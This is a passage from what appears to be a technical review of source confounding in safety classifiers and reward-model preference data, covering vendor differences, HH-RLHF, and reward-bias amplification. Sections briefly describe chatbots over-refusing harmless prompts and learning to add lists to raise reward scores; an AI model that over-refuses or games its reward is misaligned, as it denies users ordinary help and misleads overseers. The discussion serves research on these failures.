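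Source confounding is therefore enough to make an internal AUC of 0.996 nearly worthless as evidence, but it probably doesn't explain most of the drop to 0.912. The mixed datasets suggest that ordinary failure to transfer explains a substantial part of that drop. The published results don't show exactly how much each contributes.

### What matched harmless examples would add

Reweighting only works on datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, and 11 of Fomin's 17 datasets, with 61% of the prompts, contain only one kind. A developer could reweight the six mixed datasets alone, but each harmless prompt in the dataset that is 95% harmful would need a weight of 7.8. The formula for effective numbers shows that the developer would then have the equivalent of about 4,400 harmless prompts, compared with 55,950 in the full pool.

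The alternative is to add the missing combination, as Wang and colleagues did for testing. If a developer added one harmless counterpart, in the same style, for every prompt in the six all-harmful datasets, the AUC from the dataset alone would fall from 0.974 to 0.85. It would stay that high because the dataset would still determine the label of every prompt in the five all-harmless datasets. Removing those five would lower the AUC to 0.69 and leave both labels in every remaining dataset, so reweighting could then lower it to 0.5. The developer could keep the all-harmless datasets for measuring false alarms on ordinary text.

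A small number of matched harmless prompts would not be enough. If a dataset had 10,000 harmful prompts and 100 matched harmless ones, each harmless one would need a weight of about 54.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built about 520,000 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They took harmful requests from 31 public sources and had a language model rewrite each one as an ordinary person might type it, then write a harmless version that kept as many of the same words as possible. Both requests in a pair come from the same original source and were written by the same model, so the original source can't predict the label. Wu and Wei also kept each pair together when they split the data into training and test sets.

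Writing the pairs introduced new cues. The word "never" appeared only in the harmful member in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one, and "own" had the opposite imbalance, of 14,815 pairs. Wu and Wei tracked such words during the writing and edited many of the pairs afterwards, which roughly halved both imbalances. An automatic check also flagged the labels in about 5% of the pairs as possibly wrong. Some of these pairs had requests labeled harmful that seemed too mild, and a few had requests labeled harmless that seemed harmful.

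They built the matched pairs partly because existing datasets were too easy. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier using only which words and word pairs appeared in a text had an AUC between 0.70 and 1.00. Confounding could explain these scores, but so could real differences in wording, since harmful requests often do contain different words from harmless ones. Matched pairs make it possible to distinguish the two explanations because they leave fewer words that could predict the label.

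Including harmless examples that look harmful does not fully remove the confounding. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes a test set of harmless prompts with suspicious wording, which are good for exposing a classifier that reacts to particular words. But those prompts come from one dataset and the harmful ones from another, so the source still determines the label.

Developers can make matched examples of software-generated text without having someone write them. Liu ran the same sequence of software actions twice, once in a clean environment and once with planted text, and labelled an output as altered only if it differed from its clean counterpart. The clean and altered outputs therefore had the same format and origin.

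### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A leave-one-source-out test is harder to interpret for single-label datasets than for hospitals. An AUC needs both labels, so on 11 of Fomin's datasets the only available measure is the share of prompts that the probe classifies correctly at a fixed cut-off. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, rank each held-out dataset's harmful prompts against one shared pool of harmless prompts. This gives every dataset with harmful prompts an AUC, but most of the comparisons are again between prompts from different datasets, so a probe could do well by distinguishing prompts written for safety tests from ordinary chat.

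Pooling the held-out predictions causes another problem, because the predictions for each dataset come from a probe trained on different data. Harmful prompts make up 41% of Fomin's training data when the largest all-harmful dataset is held out, and 52% when one of the largest all-harmless datasets is held out. A model that learned only the overall base rate would therefore score the held-out harmful prompts lower than the held-out harmless ones, and its pooled AUC would be below 0.5. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes this effect and reports that it can persist when more than one example is held out at a time. Fomin gave the two labels equal total weight in every training run, which should remove most of the effect.

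Holding out one dataset also leaves closely related datasets in the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset, so some held-out test prompts were still in the training data. All of these duplicates were harmless prompts shared among the all-harmless datasets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) mentions an evaluation that both holds out datasets and removes duplicates across them. When Fomin held out all datasets of the same broad category together, the AUC dropped by another 2.8 points.

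The gap between internal and held-out scores does not seem to be specific to Fomin's choice of datasets. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets. The best probe had an average AUC of 0.918 on the seven held-out datasets that contained both labels, compared with 0.998 in the internal test.

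## What changes when the labels are preferences from several vendors

A safety classifier learns from labels on single texts. Chatbot developers also collect preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label marking which one someone preferred. They use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chatbot to write responses that get high scores.

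Many developers buy these pairs from outside vendors. *Preference Data*, Lambert's textbook chapter on this kind of training, describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with the first weeks spent on calibration. If the early batches followed different instructions from the later ones, one contract can contain more than one source. Lambert also calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

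### An offset that cancels

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(score 1 − score 2), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

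Suppose one vendor's raters like everything more, which adds an offset *b* to every score they would give. Both responses in a pair receive it, so it cancels:

(score 1 + *b*) − (score 2 + *b*) = score 1 − score 2

The offset can even differ for every prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves the probability of the data unchanged. A reward model therefore can't fit the pairs better by recognising that a prompt came from a generous vendor.

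Comparing base rates doesn't help much here either, because the label is "the first response won", and shuffling the order of the responses brings its rate to about 50% at every vendor. The reweighting formula used for hospitals A and B would then give every pair a weight of 1.

The offset cancels only if the same raters judged both responses. Lambert describes a simple way to make pairs from ratings by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. If vendor A rated the first and vendor B the second, the difference between the ratings includes the difference between the vendors' offsets. When a rater compares responses to two different prompts, the rater's generosity still cancels, but a liking for one of the prompts does not. Such comparisons may still be worth collecting, since *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports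 that they produced better reward models than comparisons within one prompt.

### Ratings of the same responses

When people label responses one at a time, with a rating or a thumbs-up, the offset between vendors does not cancel. Suppose two vendors judge equally many responses of equal quality, and A's raters give a thumbs-up to 70% while B's give one to 50%. If the prompts reveal the vendor, a model that predicts the label from the vendor alone has an AUC of 0.60.

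The harm depends on how the developer uses the scores. An offset tied to the prompt raises the scores of all responses to that prompt equally, so it doesn't change which response is best. The offset does matter if the developer keeps all responses above a fixed score for further training, because too many of A's responses will pass. It also matters if the vendors used different chatbots to write the responses, because the model can then tie the offset to one chatbot's style and give that style higher scores for every prompt.

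Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and preferences for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators hired through the vendor Scale AI rated the helpfulness of each of two responses from 0 to 4, then said which was better and by how much, with no option to call a tie. The difference between the two ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But when the ratings were equal, the annotators' combined judgement still favoured one response 45.5% of the time.

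A generous rater who gives two responses a 4 and a 3 and a strict rater who gives them a 3 and a 2 imply the same preference. If the generous rater gives both responses a 4, however, the scores show no preference, though a direct comparison could still record one.

The best reward model trained only on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models pick the better response, and the best one trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. The format made almost no difference. However, a single vendor supplied all the labels, so these results don't show whether comparisons protect against differences between vendors.

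### When vendors prefer different things

Pairs do not remove a difference in what raters like. Suppose vendors A and B each label pairs in which one response has bullet points and the other is plain prose, and the two are otherwise equally good. The bulleted response wins 80% of A's pairs and 40% of B's. A reward model that sees only this feature gives bullets a weight equal to the log-odds of winning:

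weight = ln(win rate / (1 − win rate))

| Training pairs | Bulleted response wins | Weight on bullets |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 80% | 1.39 |
| B only | 40% | −0.41 |
| Half from each vendor | 60% | 0.41 |
| A quarter from A, the rest from B | 50% | 0 |
| 90% from A | 76% | 1.15 |

The equal pool produces a weight that fits neither vendor and has the wrong sign for B. As with the two pools of toxicity annotators, the result depends on how many labels each vendor supplied. If the developer assigned prompts at random, the vendors differ only in their standards.

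If A labelled questions about coding and B labelled questions about travel, the model can learn a weight on bullets of 1.39 for coding prompts and −0.41 for travel prompts. These weights don't cancel when the two responses are compared, because only one response in each pair has bullets. When a new prompt looks 90% likely to have come from A and 10% likely to have come from B, the best guess from the training data is that bullets win 76% of the time. The model blends the vendors' preferences as it blended the two hospitals' base rates.

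Learning a different preference for each kind of prompt can be correct. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a good summary should be more concise than good creative writing. Coding answers may likewise be better with bullets. But if B never labelled a coding question, the sources don't overlap there, so the data can't show whether the preference for bullets belongs to the task or to A's raters.

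This confounding can also arise with a single vendor. In another of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask about niche subjects and also prefer answers full of jargon. If raters write their own prompts, a model may learn that everyone who asks about those subjects wants jargon. Random assignment and shared items would help, as they do with annotator pools.

### What is known about real vendors

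*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a published comparison of vendors. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for non-English prompts. Scale AI's annotators most often called one response "better", while judgements from Translated's annotators clustered around a tie or a slight preference.

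Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. Neither explanation fits all their data. Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2, and the judgements there were as hedged as Translated's. The coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones, but the judgements on them were strong.

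A difference in strength can affect the reward model, whatever its cause. The training method used for *HelpSteer3-Preference* multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". If A's raters always said "better" and B's always said "slightly better", A's pairs would count double, and the weight on bullets in the equal pool would rise from 0.41 to 0.69.

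Reward models trained on the two vendors' data also gave higher scores to different kinds of responses. Wang and colleagues tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the length and formatting of good and bad responses.

| | Trained on Scale AI's data | Trained on Translated's data |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better response when both are short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| The same, when the worse response is longer | 59.8% | 78.3% |
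| Picks the better response when both are long | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| The same, when the worse response also has formatting such as headings and lists | 75.8% | 79.8% |

Pooling the data made the reward model worse. It scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on Scale AI's data and 82.4% for the one trained on Translated's. It also scored lowest on a second benchmark, JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the vendors' different tastes in style. Reward models that write a critique before giving a score did better with the pooled data, and on JudgeBench the pooled version beat both single-vendor versions.

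These results can't isolate the effect of the vendor, because language, prompts and instructions changed along with it. No published experiment seems to have had two vendors label the same pairs, so vendor effects are inferred from public datasets.

A comparison of human and machine labellers somewhat supports that inference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best reward model, trained on human judgements, with another model whose training data included judgements by GPT-4. On three sets of test pairs labelled by people, the second model scored at most 2.2 points higher. On three sets labelled by GPT-4, it scored 10.8 to 19.2 points higher, probably because it had learned preferences particular to GPT-4.

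### Reversals between public datasets

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how preferences differ between public datasets. For each feature of interest, they had a language model judge which response showed the feature more in each of 10,000 random pairs per dataset. They then estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. Several features that raised this chance in one dataset lowered it in another.

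| Feature of the response | Tends to win | Tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke in place of advice | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| An informal tone | Reddit, LMArena | PRISM |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Mixing preference datasets is common practice, but Movva and colleagues warn that it may give a model contradictory signals. The labels in the Reddit data are upvotes, while those in LMArena are votes by visitors to a public website, who choose between two chatbots' responses. Annotators for HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, but on LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points.

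Preferences about bullet points did not reverse in this way. Raters across the datasets tended to prefer structured formatting to plain prose, so vendor B's raters would be unusual. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, and a vendor who recruited mostly such people could produce B's numbers.

Win rates can differ for reasons other than taste. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Most of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues think the responses lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

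Movva and colleagues also show that reversing a small number of labels can make a large difference. They reversed up to 1,000 labels on the LMArena pairs with the clearest contrast between refusing and complying. A reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores barely changed. But reversing labels is a decision to put the developer's preferences above those of the people who voted.

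### When the preferred responses come from one model

An offset also doesn't cancel if it belongs to the language model that wrote the response, because the two responses in a pair may come from different models. If one model's responses win 80% of their pairs, a reward model can give that model's style a weight of 1.39, regardless of why the responses won. If they win every pair, there is no best weight, because a larger one always fits the data better.

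Some preference datasets take all the preferred responses from one model and all the rejected ones from another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, mention a public dataset from Intel in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses and a smaller, weaker model wrote the rejected ones. They tested a similar design with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each of 10,000 safety-related prompts, they paired a preferred response from GPT-4o with a rejected one from the chatbot being trained. A simple linear classifier could tell the two kinds of response apart almost perfectly, and the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps.

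The chatbots remained unsafe, with 54% of harmful test requests succeeding on average across six of them. Only 14% succeeded when each chatbot wrote both responses and a reward model chose between them.

Some of that gap may come from label quality, since the first method assumed that GPT-4o's response was safer. When a reward model instead chose the best and worst responses from a pool, 22% of the requests succeeded on average. That is much closer to 14%, even though the pool was written by 11 models.

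It is also unclear which cues the chatbots used. In a similar setup where the preferred responses came from the original dataset, Wang and colleagues matched the average length of the responses, removed formatting marks, and selected pairs that were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these changes lowered the success rate by more than two points.

### How training amplifies the error

A reward model with a slight taste for bullets can produce a chatbot that almost always uses them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the chatbot that best balances high scores against staying close to its original behaviour:

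new probability of a response ∝ original probability × e^(score / β)

The setting β controls how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. With the pooled weight of 0.41 and a β of 1, a chatbot that originally uses bullets half the time will use them 60% of the time, which matches the raters' choices. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 ten times, and the share rises to 98%. Vendor B's raters, who usually preferred prose, would almost never get prose. Real training usually stops before the optimum these figures assume, so the shift may be smaller.

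The same formula magnifies a weight attached to one language model's style. An offset that depends only on the prompt is harmless, because it multiplies the probability of every response to that prompt by the same factor.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced such a bias from the data to the chatbot. To 71,600 preference pairs that contained no lists or bold text, they added pairs in which the responses were identical except that the preferred one had a list. After they added about 500 such pairs, or 0.7%, the reward model favoured a list over the same text without one in 77.5% of cases, up from 51%. So few pairs were enough partly because nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them, as another vendor's pairs might in a real pool.

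Zhang and colleagues then trained chatbots with a reward model biased towards lists and bold text. The chatbots' bias grew most when the reward model kept scoring their newest responses during training. One round of this training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000. Adding a list is easier than improving an answer, so a chatbot trained this way quickly learns to raise its score by adding lists.

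Deleting every pair that contained lists or bold text removed 57% of an unfiltered dataset and made the reward model less accurate. Splitting the score into one part for quality and another for format worked better, reducing the reward model's preference for lists from 92.5% to 53% with little loss of accuracy.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised long responses while training a chatbot, its responses got shorter, but it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. The researchers prove that no test of the reward model on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect when one bias has replaced another, and recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery in the trained chatbot's own responses.

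## Helpfulness and harmlessness labels in one preference dataset

A developer can create two data sources without hiring a second vendor by giving annotators two sets of instructions, as Anthropic did when it collected HH-RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the two tasks. In one, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful response, which then counted as the rejected one. A prompt about planning a holiday would therefore come with a helpfulness label, and one about planning a bank robbery with a harmlessness label.

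| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The first chatbot | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The first chatbot's best drafts (usually out of 16), chosen by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Later chatbots trained on the feedback | 22,000 | 0 |

The responses also hint at whether a comparison was judged for helpfulness or harmlessness, because the first chatbot's unranked responses make up 95% of the harmlessness comparisons but only 37% of the helpfulness ones.

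As with pairs from different vendors, comparing base rates would not reveal any of this. The difference is in which features the preferred responses have. Suppose one response in each pair refuses the request and the other complies, and the refusal is preferred in 80% of the harmlessness pairs and 20% of the helpfulness pairs. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt will give refusals a weight of 1.39 on red-teaming prompts and −1.39 on ordinary ones.

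Helpfulness prompts and red-teaming prompts are easy to tell apart. Bai and colleagues measured how far a model's internal features for each prompt lay from those for typical helpfulness prompts. This distance separated the two kinds with an AUC of about 0.85, even though the method used no red-teaming examples. Adding ten such examples raised the AUC to 0.94.

Bai and colleagues suggest that their reward models may first classify a prompt and then score the responses by the standard for that type of prompt. Models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did significantly worse than chance on the other, while models trained on a mixture could do well on both. When the team multiplied the weight of the harmlessness data by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The larger model may have lost less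 accuracy because it was better at separating the two types of prompt, and so compromised less between the standards.

### Three conditions for learning a preference

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preference learning as a causal question about which response a person would choose if shown a particular prompt and pair of responses. They borrow three assumptions from causal inference, all of which are questionable for HH-RLHF.

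The first is consistency, which requires the recorded label to be the choice that the annotator would make whenever they saw that pair under those conditions. In HH-RLHF, "preferred" can mean "more helpful" or "less harmful", so the same pair could have two different labels. Adding the objective to each example's description fixes this.

The data must also have no unobserved confounding, meaning that nothing unrecorded affects both which pairs people judge and which response they choose. In HH-RLHF, the objective affects both, because crowdworkers wrote different prompts for the two tasks. Recording the objective also removes this confounding, provided that nothing else links the prompts to the choices.

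Recording it does not provide overlap, the third condition. Each objective must have some chance of applying to each kind of example:

P(objective | prompt, responses) > 0 for both objectives

No dataset can contain every possible text, so this condition has to hold for broad kinds of prompts and responses. It fails in HH-RLHF because nobody judged the responses to red-teaming prompts for helpfulness.

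In the refusal example, the log-odds that a refusal wins are 2.77 higher when the prompt is harmful and the objective is harmlessness. The two always change together in the training data, so a model can't learn from those data how much of the difference is due to each, even if it is given the objective as an input. The table gives the predicted probability that a refusal wins.

| The model attributes the gap to | Harmful prompt, harmlessness | Ordinary prompt, helpfulness | Harmful prompt, helpfulness | Ordinary prompt, harmlessness |
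|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| The objective | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Both equally | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The training data contain only the first two combinations, so all three models fit the data equally well and would get the same score on an internal test.

### Adding mismatched labels

To test the missing combinations, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar needed labels whose objective did not depend on the kind of prompt. They used a version of HH-RLHF from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which studies what happens when a reward model's input omits something that affects people's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues had first trained models on the original labels, but the models could identify the kind of prompt and apply the matching standard. The team therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model,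 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied ρ, the share of training examples whose prompt type matched the objective behind the label. At ρ = 1, every prompt has its usual objective, as in the original data. At ρ = 0.5, the prompt type gives no information about the objective. They compared three reward models that were all given the objective. The last column gives accuracy on mismatched examples after training at ρ = 1, where guessing would score 50%.

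| Reward model | How it uses the objective | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Takes it as an extra input | 54.9% |
| Separate heads | Shares its internal features, but has a separate final scorer for each objective | 53.8% |
| Separate heads with an adversary | Does the same, and trains the shared features so that a second network can't identify the objective from them | 53.5% |

None of the designs compensated for the missing overlap, and they differed little from one another. Accuracy on mismatched examples recovered as ρ fell. When ρ was 0.9 or lower, separate heads did better than the base model, and adding the adversary improved the result further.

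Somewhat surprisingly, separate heads didn't help at ρ = 1. In the refusal example, the helpfulness head would learn from ordinary prompts that refusals lose, but it could apply this to harmful prompts only if the shared features represented refusals the same way for both kinds of prompt. If the network represents "refusing a robber" and "refusing a tourist" differently, the helpfulness head has been trained only on the second, and nothing in that training would make it score the first sensibly. The adversary should make the two representations more similar, but at ρ = 1 it does so by removing the information that distinguishes harmful prompts from ordinary ones, which a model may need to judge the responses at all.

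A small amount of overlap goes a long way in theory. If half the prompts are of each kind, reweighting to make prompt and objective independent leaves the equivalent of 4ρ(1 − ρ) of the original examples:

| ρ | Mismatched pairs out of 10,000 | Weight of each | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 2,500 | 2 | 7,500 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 5 | 3,600 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 396 |
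| 1 | 0 | Undefined | None |

The link between prompt and objective is still strong at ρ = 0.9, where the phi coefficient is 0.8. In the photoacoustic study, networks were already biased at 0.25. But 1,000 mismatched pairs are enough for a model to learn to distinguish prompt from objective. A developer could get these pairs by sending a tenth of each team's pairs to the other team.

The relabelling makes the size of the recovery uncertain. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' data, people supplied the matched labels and GPT-3.5 the mismatched ones, so the labeller changes along with the objective. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it applied the same standard. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about as often, but GPT-3.5's disagreement with the human labels could still lower accuracy on mismatched examples, whatever the model had learned. As ρ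 falls, the training data may also include more of GPT-3.5's labels, so part of the recovery could come from learning how GPT-3.5 tends to label. Similarly, reward models trained partly on GPT-4's labels did better on tests that GPT-4 had labelled. Having GPT-3.5 label every pair by both standards would remove this complication.

### Features that hide the domain

Adversarial training did little for clinical text, but researchers have had more success using it to carry preferences from one domain to another. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, present a method called DIAL. It needs labelled preference pairs from one domain, such as questions and answers in English, and unlabelled text from another, such as Korean. Training repeats three steps:

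1. A critic network estimates the distance between the two domains' internal features, defined as the least movement needed to turn one set into the other.
2. The language model adjusts its features to shrink that distance.
3. A single scorer learns from the labelled pairs to rank the preferred response higher.

DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% in transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, compared with training on the labelled domain alone. On a safety dataset with only ten labelled pairs, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. The gains were less clear in transfer from fragments of student essays to whole essays, where a simpler method did as well as DIAL on one of two measures.

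Wu and Choudhury also prove a limit on the error in the unlabelled domain:

error in new domain ≤ error in labelled domain + (K / 2) × distance between domains

K is the fastest rate at which the model's score can change as the text changes. The proof measures both errors against the same true reward, so it assumes that people in the two domains want the same thing. That assumption is reasonable for translation, since a good answer in English is usually still good in Korean.

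Assuming that both sources share one preference standard would be a mistake for HH-RLHF, on which Wu and Choudhury did not test DIAL. Suppose only the harmlessness data have labels, and DIAL makes their features indistinguishable from those of the helpfulness data. The scorer learns to favour refusals, which is right for 80% of the harmlessness pairs. It then favours refusals on helpfulness pairs too, where it is right only 20% of the time. Matching the features does not help, because the two sources have conflicting standards. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversarial model avoids this failure by keeping a separate scorer for each objective, but it needs labels for both.

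Hiding the domain can fail even when there is one correct standard. Wu and Choudhury describe a model that must pick the odd one out of a list. If the labelled lists contain fruits and one vegetable, and the unlabelled lists contain vegetables and one fruit, the model can make the features match across the two kinds of list while learning the rule "not fruit". That rule is always right on the labelled lists and always wrong on the unlabelled ones. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied unlabelled data. In their experiments with five food categories, DIAL still raised average accuracy from 32% to 56%, where guessing would score 20%.

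### When the prompt should decide the standard

An obvious objection is that none of this is a fault. A chatbot should help with holidays and refuse to help with robberies, so a reward model ought to apply different standards to the two kinds of request. Bai and colleagues wanted this behaviour and regarded it as a success. On this view, an accuracy below 55% on mismatched examples hardly matters, because nobody plans to reward a chatbot for helping with a robbery.

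Siththaranjan and colleagues' results give the objection some support. They trained reward models on the relabelled data without giving the models the objective, then tested them on ordinary helpfulness comparisons and on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful response |
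|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The third model could not infer the objective from the prompt, so it learned a compromise between the two objectives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model without this information ranks responses by their average chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative, a voting rule known as the Borda count. In the refusal example, with half the labels from each objective, refusals win 50% of the time on every kind of prompt and get a weight of zero. Removing the correlation between prompt and objective can therefore make a reward model less safe, unless the developer also supplies the objective.

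The objection holds only if the model has learned to recognise harmful requests, but it may have learned only to recognise red-teamers' prompts. A user might ask how to kill a Python process, which is a harmless question about stopping a computer program. If the wording makes the question look 70% likely to be a red-teaming prompt, the model will predict that a refusal wins 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and will favour refusing. A dangerous request that reads like homework might look only 10% likely to be red teaming, in which case the model will predict that a refusal wins 26% of the time and will favour complying.

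The distinction depends on which standard the developer would want if the other team had received the same prompt. The developer would want the harmlessness standard for a robbery question even if it had gone to the helpfulness team by accident, so a model that uses that standard is following the intended policy. If the Python question had gone to the red team, the developer would not want the harmlessness standard to lead to a refusal, and a model that applies it anyway is confounded. Developers can check for this with matched prompts like those for safety classifiers, writing harmless questions in a red-teamer's style and harmful ones in an ordinary user's.

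Lack of overlap can also worsen responses to prompts that really are dangerous. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to training too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores very well on red-teaming prompts. The best reply to a harmful request might explain the problem and try to talk the person out of it, but the crowdworkers had been picking the worse response, so the data contained little information about good responses. Judging some of those responses for helpfulness would have supplied some of that information. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts when training the chatbot, and planned to have crowdworkers choose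 the best response in future.

Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately also lets the developer decide how to weigh them. A service for emergency doctors could give helpfulness more weight on questions about overdoses than a service for teenagers would. The developer can see this rule and change it, as they can when they supply a hospital's name to a diagnostic model. They have no such control when a model produces a single score and has learned the rule from its training prompts. However, separate scores are trustworthy on dangerous questions only if people have judged responses to such questions for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

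### When nobody recorded the objective

HH-RLHF is unusually easy to study because Anthropic gathered it in two collections, so the objective behind each label is known. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that knowing the objective is rare. Annotators may interpret the same instructions differently or switch standards from one prompt to the next, and training either separate heads or their adversary requires a record of which standard applied.

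Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, doesn't need source labels. The reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and a wide range suggests that people were judging by different standards. The developer can then train the chatbot on a score near the bottom of the range, which penalises responses that only one standard favours. In one version of the method, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

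The method also measures how much of the variation in scores the text explains, and a low share is a warning sign for the whole dataset. In one version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. But those figures come from the relabelled data, where the prompt did not reveal the objective. In the original HH-RLHF, a reward model can infer the standard from the prompt, which leaves little disagreement to detect. The share would therefore probably be high, giving no warning that prompt and standard are confounded.

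Asking annotators for their reasons is more direct. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) trains reward models on preferences with stated reasons. When conditions changed after training, these models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. The experiments involved simulated agents, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. In a preference dataset like HH-RLHF, though, a reason such as "it explains the steps clearly" or "it won't help with a crime" would often reveal which standard the annotator had used. Someone would still have to collect judgements by the other standard.

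## Response models and recruitment waves in PRISM and Community Alignment

Unlike the public version of HH-RLHF, the newer preference datasets PRISM and Community Alignment show which annotator made each choice. PRISM also names the model that wrote each response. Researchers can therefore study two more kinds of source, the response model and the recruitment wave in which an annotator joined.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each participant's opening message went to up to four language models from a pool of 21, and the participant rated every reply from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then wrote both replies in each later turn. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep replies to 50 words so that length would not drive the ratings.

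In Community Alignment, one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writes all four responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the best. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons this way from 3,603 annotators in five countries, as they report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They had found that using many models adds surprisingly little variety. When a model wrote four independent responses to an everyday prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across the models tested. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values in a single request raised this to 60%. Without such variety the data lack overlap, because annotators can't show a preference for traditional values if no response expresses them.

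Using a single response model should prevent a reward model from learning which model people like best. But in the first turn of each conversation, three of the four responses come from the request for diverse values, and the fourth is Llama's default reply. If annotators choose the default reply unusually often or unusually rarely, a reward model could still learn to recognise its style.

### Measuring what a reward model memorises

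Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment, which has about 770 annotators. For each preference pair, they measured counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation = P(chosen response wins | pair in training) − P(chosen response wins | pair held out)

Each P is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice, averaged over several training runs. If the average is 0.9 when the pair was in the training data and 0.4 when it was not, memorisation is 0.5. A pair with averages of 0.9 and 0.85 has the same memorisation, 0.05, as a pair with averages of 0.3 and 0.25, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

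They made 25 training subsets and trained a reward model on each. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and held out of the other five. They split the data by annotator, so a reward model could not learn a held-out annotator's tastes from that person's other conversations. Each pair's held-out average came from only five runs, so its standard error could be as high as 0.22.

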